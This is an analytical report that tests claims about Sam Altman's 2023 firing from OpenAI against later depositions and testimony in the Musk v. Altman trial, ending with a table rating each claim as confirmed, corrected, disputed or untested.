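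Levine described two ways of running a company. In one, directors supervise the chief executive and replace anyone who falls short. In the other, common at start-ups, the chief executive is the main source of the company's value, and the directors give advice when asked. OpenAI's board believed it was in the first kind of company because the founding documents gave it that power. Levine wrote that it learned otherwise from the investors in about 48 hours. He joked that if Altman made so much difference to the company's value, "he gets to lie to the board all he wants". OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, he noted, and some investors had supposedly been ready to write their shares down to zero while Altman was out.

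Levine's column is better at explaining why the firing failed than at showing that it was wrong. The directors' first duty was to OpenAI's mission, and investors had signed papers accepting that. thezvi also argued that OpenAI could easily have continued under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. On that view, the shares would have become worthless because the staff were about to leave with Altman, not because he was irreplaceable. The distinction did little to help the directors that weekend, since they could not stop the staff from leaving.

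*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* focused more on the result. It said Altman had come out of the affair "in a strong position" to build a faster-growing, for-profit company, and that without him OpenAI would have different priorities and a different future, though it did not say whether that future would have been better or worse.

Newton returned to the board's silence in Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, whose subheading asks whether it would have mattered if people had known the reasons at the time. In a passage reproduced by asator, he imagined the directors announcing, on the day of the firing, everything they knew. He thought Hagey's reporting settled what the board had meant by "not consistently candid".

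In November 2023, Newton wrote in Platformer that the board could not have beaten Altman, however well it had explained itself. He may have been right about most of the staff, who had millions of dollars at stake. A fuller statement would have had a better chance of persuading the few people who were asking for reasons and had some power over the outcome, such as Murati, the other executives and Shear.

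## Which of its claims have held up in later reporting and under oath?

Six months after Hagey's article appeared, lawyers in Musk v. Altman showed it to Sutskever as Exhibit 20 at his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He said he was not familiar with it. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him two sentences from it.

Sutskever confirmed the first claim, that he had been waiting until the "board dynamics" allowed Altman's replacement. He had wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in quick succession. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before those departures.

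The second was the line about employees cheering. Sutskever said he had not expected staff to cheer, only that they would not feel strongly either way. The correction is small, since he still didn't foresee that nearly all of them would threaten to leave.

The public transcript omits long stretches of the questioning, and one gap begins just as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, points Sutskever to a sentence in the article. Sutskever may have confirmed or corrected other passages of the article in the missing testimony.

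### How Sutskever put the memo together

Sutskever testified that he wrote the memo because the independent directors asked him to. He had already told them what he thought of Altman, and one of them, "most likely Adam D'Angelo", then asked whether he had screenshots. If Sutskever remembered correctly, D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his board seat, helped build the written case against Altman.

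On the first page of his memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and pitted his executives against one another. Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because they were the ones he had been talking to. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

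Hagey's main claim about Murati held up well. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her, and he thought she had also given him the texts between Altman and Brockman that he included. When Eddy asked whom else he had consulted, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or to Yoon about the HR meetings. The memo's account of why Altman had left Y Combinator came from Lightcap through Murati, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the people he had named, and that he had fully believed Murati.

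Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not discuss the suggestion with them afterwards and did not know whether they had followed it up. He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But when she asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

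Some of the examples in Sutskever's memo were weak evidence that Altman had lied. According to the memo, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions, which is indecision rather than dishonesty. His evidence was stronger in the dispute over Pachocki. He said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he had heard one of those versions from Altman himself.

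Less evidence is available about the Brockman memo. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote it and sent it to the board. His lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side because, they said, nobody had asked for it.

Sutskever called the process behind the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella was harsher at the trial, calling the firing "amateur city", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported. He also said he "never got clarity" about what the board meant by a lack of candour. Microsoft was a defendant and OpenAI's largest backer, so Nadella had little reason to be kind to the old board. Sutskever's criticism is harder to dismiss because he had voted with the board.

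Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI company he announced in 2024, but he also still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, too. His stake gave him a reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, so his refusal to take back what he had written about its chief executive carries some weight. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Musk's lawyers cited the stake when they asked to treat him as a hostile witness at the trial. The judge refused, but gave lawyers on both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

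### Toner's seat and the talks with Anthropic

Sutskever's testimony partly supports Hagey's account of the attempt to remove Toner. He confirmed that he and Altman had discussed her leaving the board and that he had supported it "at least at one point". But he could not remember the specifics of the conversation, so his testimony does not confirm Altman's alleged lie to him that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

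He also gave some support to Altman's side of that dispute. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish the article Toner had written. Altman was therefore not alone in objecting to it, and his objection was more than a pretext, even if he misrepresented McCauley's view.

Eddy then asked about a merger with Anthropic. Reuters' sources had said in November 2023 that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, but Sutskever said that either Toner contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her. The contact came on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, he said, with a proposal that the companies merge and Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and they then held another call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela.

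Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea of merging with Anthropic. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, though he could not say definitely whether anyone had argued for a merger. The talks ended very soon after they began because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe.

Before asking about the merger, Eddy asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and the foundation's links to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Those questions could make readers suspect that Toner was acting for a competitor. But according to Sutskever, the merger proposal came after Altman was fired, when the directors needed someone to run the company, so the proposal is poor evidence of why they fired him.

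Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. He paraphrased Toner as replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think it was true then.

### One claim followed through: GPT-4 Turbo

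The excerpt's most extensively documented allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey reported that Altman told Murati the lawyers had exempted the model from safety review, and that Kwon denied saying so.

Sutskever's memo covered the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. At the deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but his knowledge was secondhand.

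*The New Yorker* reported the allegation in its April 2026 investigation of Altman. Murati made it herself in a recorded deposition played in court on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's view, she replied, "No." According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, she said she had confirmed that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" and called this a "misalignment" between the two men.

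Sutskever's account of this claim came entirely from Murati, and Hagey and *The New Yorker* may also have relied on her or on his memo, so the four accounts may not be independent. In May 2026, Murati, to whom Altman had written, confirmed the story under oath. Her screenshot is evidence of what Altman wrote, but Kwon's side of the story, as told here, is what Murati says he told her.

Murati's word "misalignment" is also milder than Sutskever's "lying". Her testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something untrue about the lawyers' position, but weaker evidence that he knew it was untrue, because he could have misunderstood Kwon or an earlier conversation with someone else in the legal department.

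Eddy asked Sutskever, who wrote the memo to the directors, whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever did not know. If it had, the harm was to Murati's trust in Altman, and no safeguard was missed. If it had not, a false statement may have helped the model reach the public without review.

### What the former executives and directors told the jury

Murati testified about more than GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that she answered "not always" when asked whether Altman had been candid and honest with her by the autumn of 2023. She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against each other. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she was concerned that Altman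 would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to someone else. Sutskever had described the same behaviour in the dispute over Pachocki, where he did not rely on Murati to know what Altman had told him.

She said her criticism was "completely management related". This supports readers of the excerpt who thought the firing was not about AI safety, although one of her examples was about a safety review.

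Murati also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she testified. Her testimony fits her earlier objection to being given a "pivotal role" in the firing.

While the board was deciding his future that weekend, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Sam this is very bad." Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so she might gain from damage to Altman's reputation. But she would also have gained from playing down her part in the firing, and she did not deny giving the criticism. She discussed the firing again in a Bloomberg interview on 4 June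 2026, her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) described her as "characteristically careful".

Toner testified by video that a starting point for the decision to fire Altman was Sutskever contacting her to confide his concerns, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. This matches the excerpt, in which Sutskever called Toner before she spoke to Murati. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

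McCauley testified on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described a "toxic culture" at the company and the directors' doubts about whether they could trust Altman. She and Toner both lost their board seats when Altman returned, and both have an interest in showing that they were right to fire him.

Zilis, another former director, supported the claim about ChatGPT. She left the board some months before the firing, and said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the product's release "without any semblance of board communication". She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly neutral in his lawsuit, but her account agreed with what Toner had said publicly two years earlier.

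The test of GPT-4 in India also came up again in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which listed it among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, along with complaints from Sutskever and Murati about how he managed people and avoided conflict.

Sutskever confirmed in court on 11 May that he had written the memo. RTÉ reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the directors, while Bloomberg reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) that he had been thinking about his concerns for a year. Bloomberg's version fits the deposition better, because he said there that he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them.

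He said he had signed the staff letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati gave much the same reason for backing Altman's return. Their testimony helps explain why they changed sides, which had been one of the oddest parts of Hagey's story. They could still believe what they had told the directors and also think that the company would not survive without Altman.

### Altman's answer

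Altman testified the next day. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." He did not accept the other witnesses' description of him, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

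He also conceded that he had not always told the truth, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Few people could deny that under oath, and by conceding it he did not admit any of the excerpt's allegations. His general statement that he is honest doesn't establish what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, either.

Altman had more to lose than any other witness because Musk wanted the court to remove him from the leadership of a company valued at $852 billion. Altman said his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one through Y Combinator, but he also had stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted.

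### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI within two hours of starting deliberations, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). They found that the statute of limitations barred Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the final decision.

The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, xAI, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission and enriched themselves. He wanted about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. His lawyers brought up the 2023 firing largely to persuade jurors not to believe Altman. Even if Musk had sued in time and won, the verdict would not have settled the dispute over the board's reasons for firing Altman.

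| Claim in the excerpt | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever waited for the board to change before acting | Confirmed | His deposition |
| Murati supplied most of the memo's screenshots | Confirmed | His deposition: "most or all" |
| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT in advance | Confirmed | Toner and Zilis, both former directors |
| Sutskever expected employees to cheer | Corrected | He expected no strong feelings either way |
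| Altman misreported the lawyers' view on GPT-4 Turbo | Confirmed by Murati | Whether he knew it was wrong is unproven |
| Altman lied about McCauley wanting Toner gone | Untested | Sutskever recalled discussing Toner's removal with Altman, but not what Altman told him |
| Altman was repeatedly dishonest | Disputed | Sutskever, Murati and Toner against Altman |
| The directors kept quiet to protect Murati | Untested | She testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification |
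| A dinner-party remark alerted the board to the Startup Fund | Untested | Filings confirm who owned the fund, but not how the directors found out |
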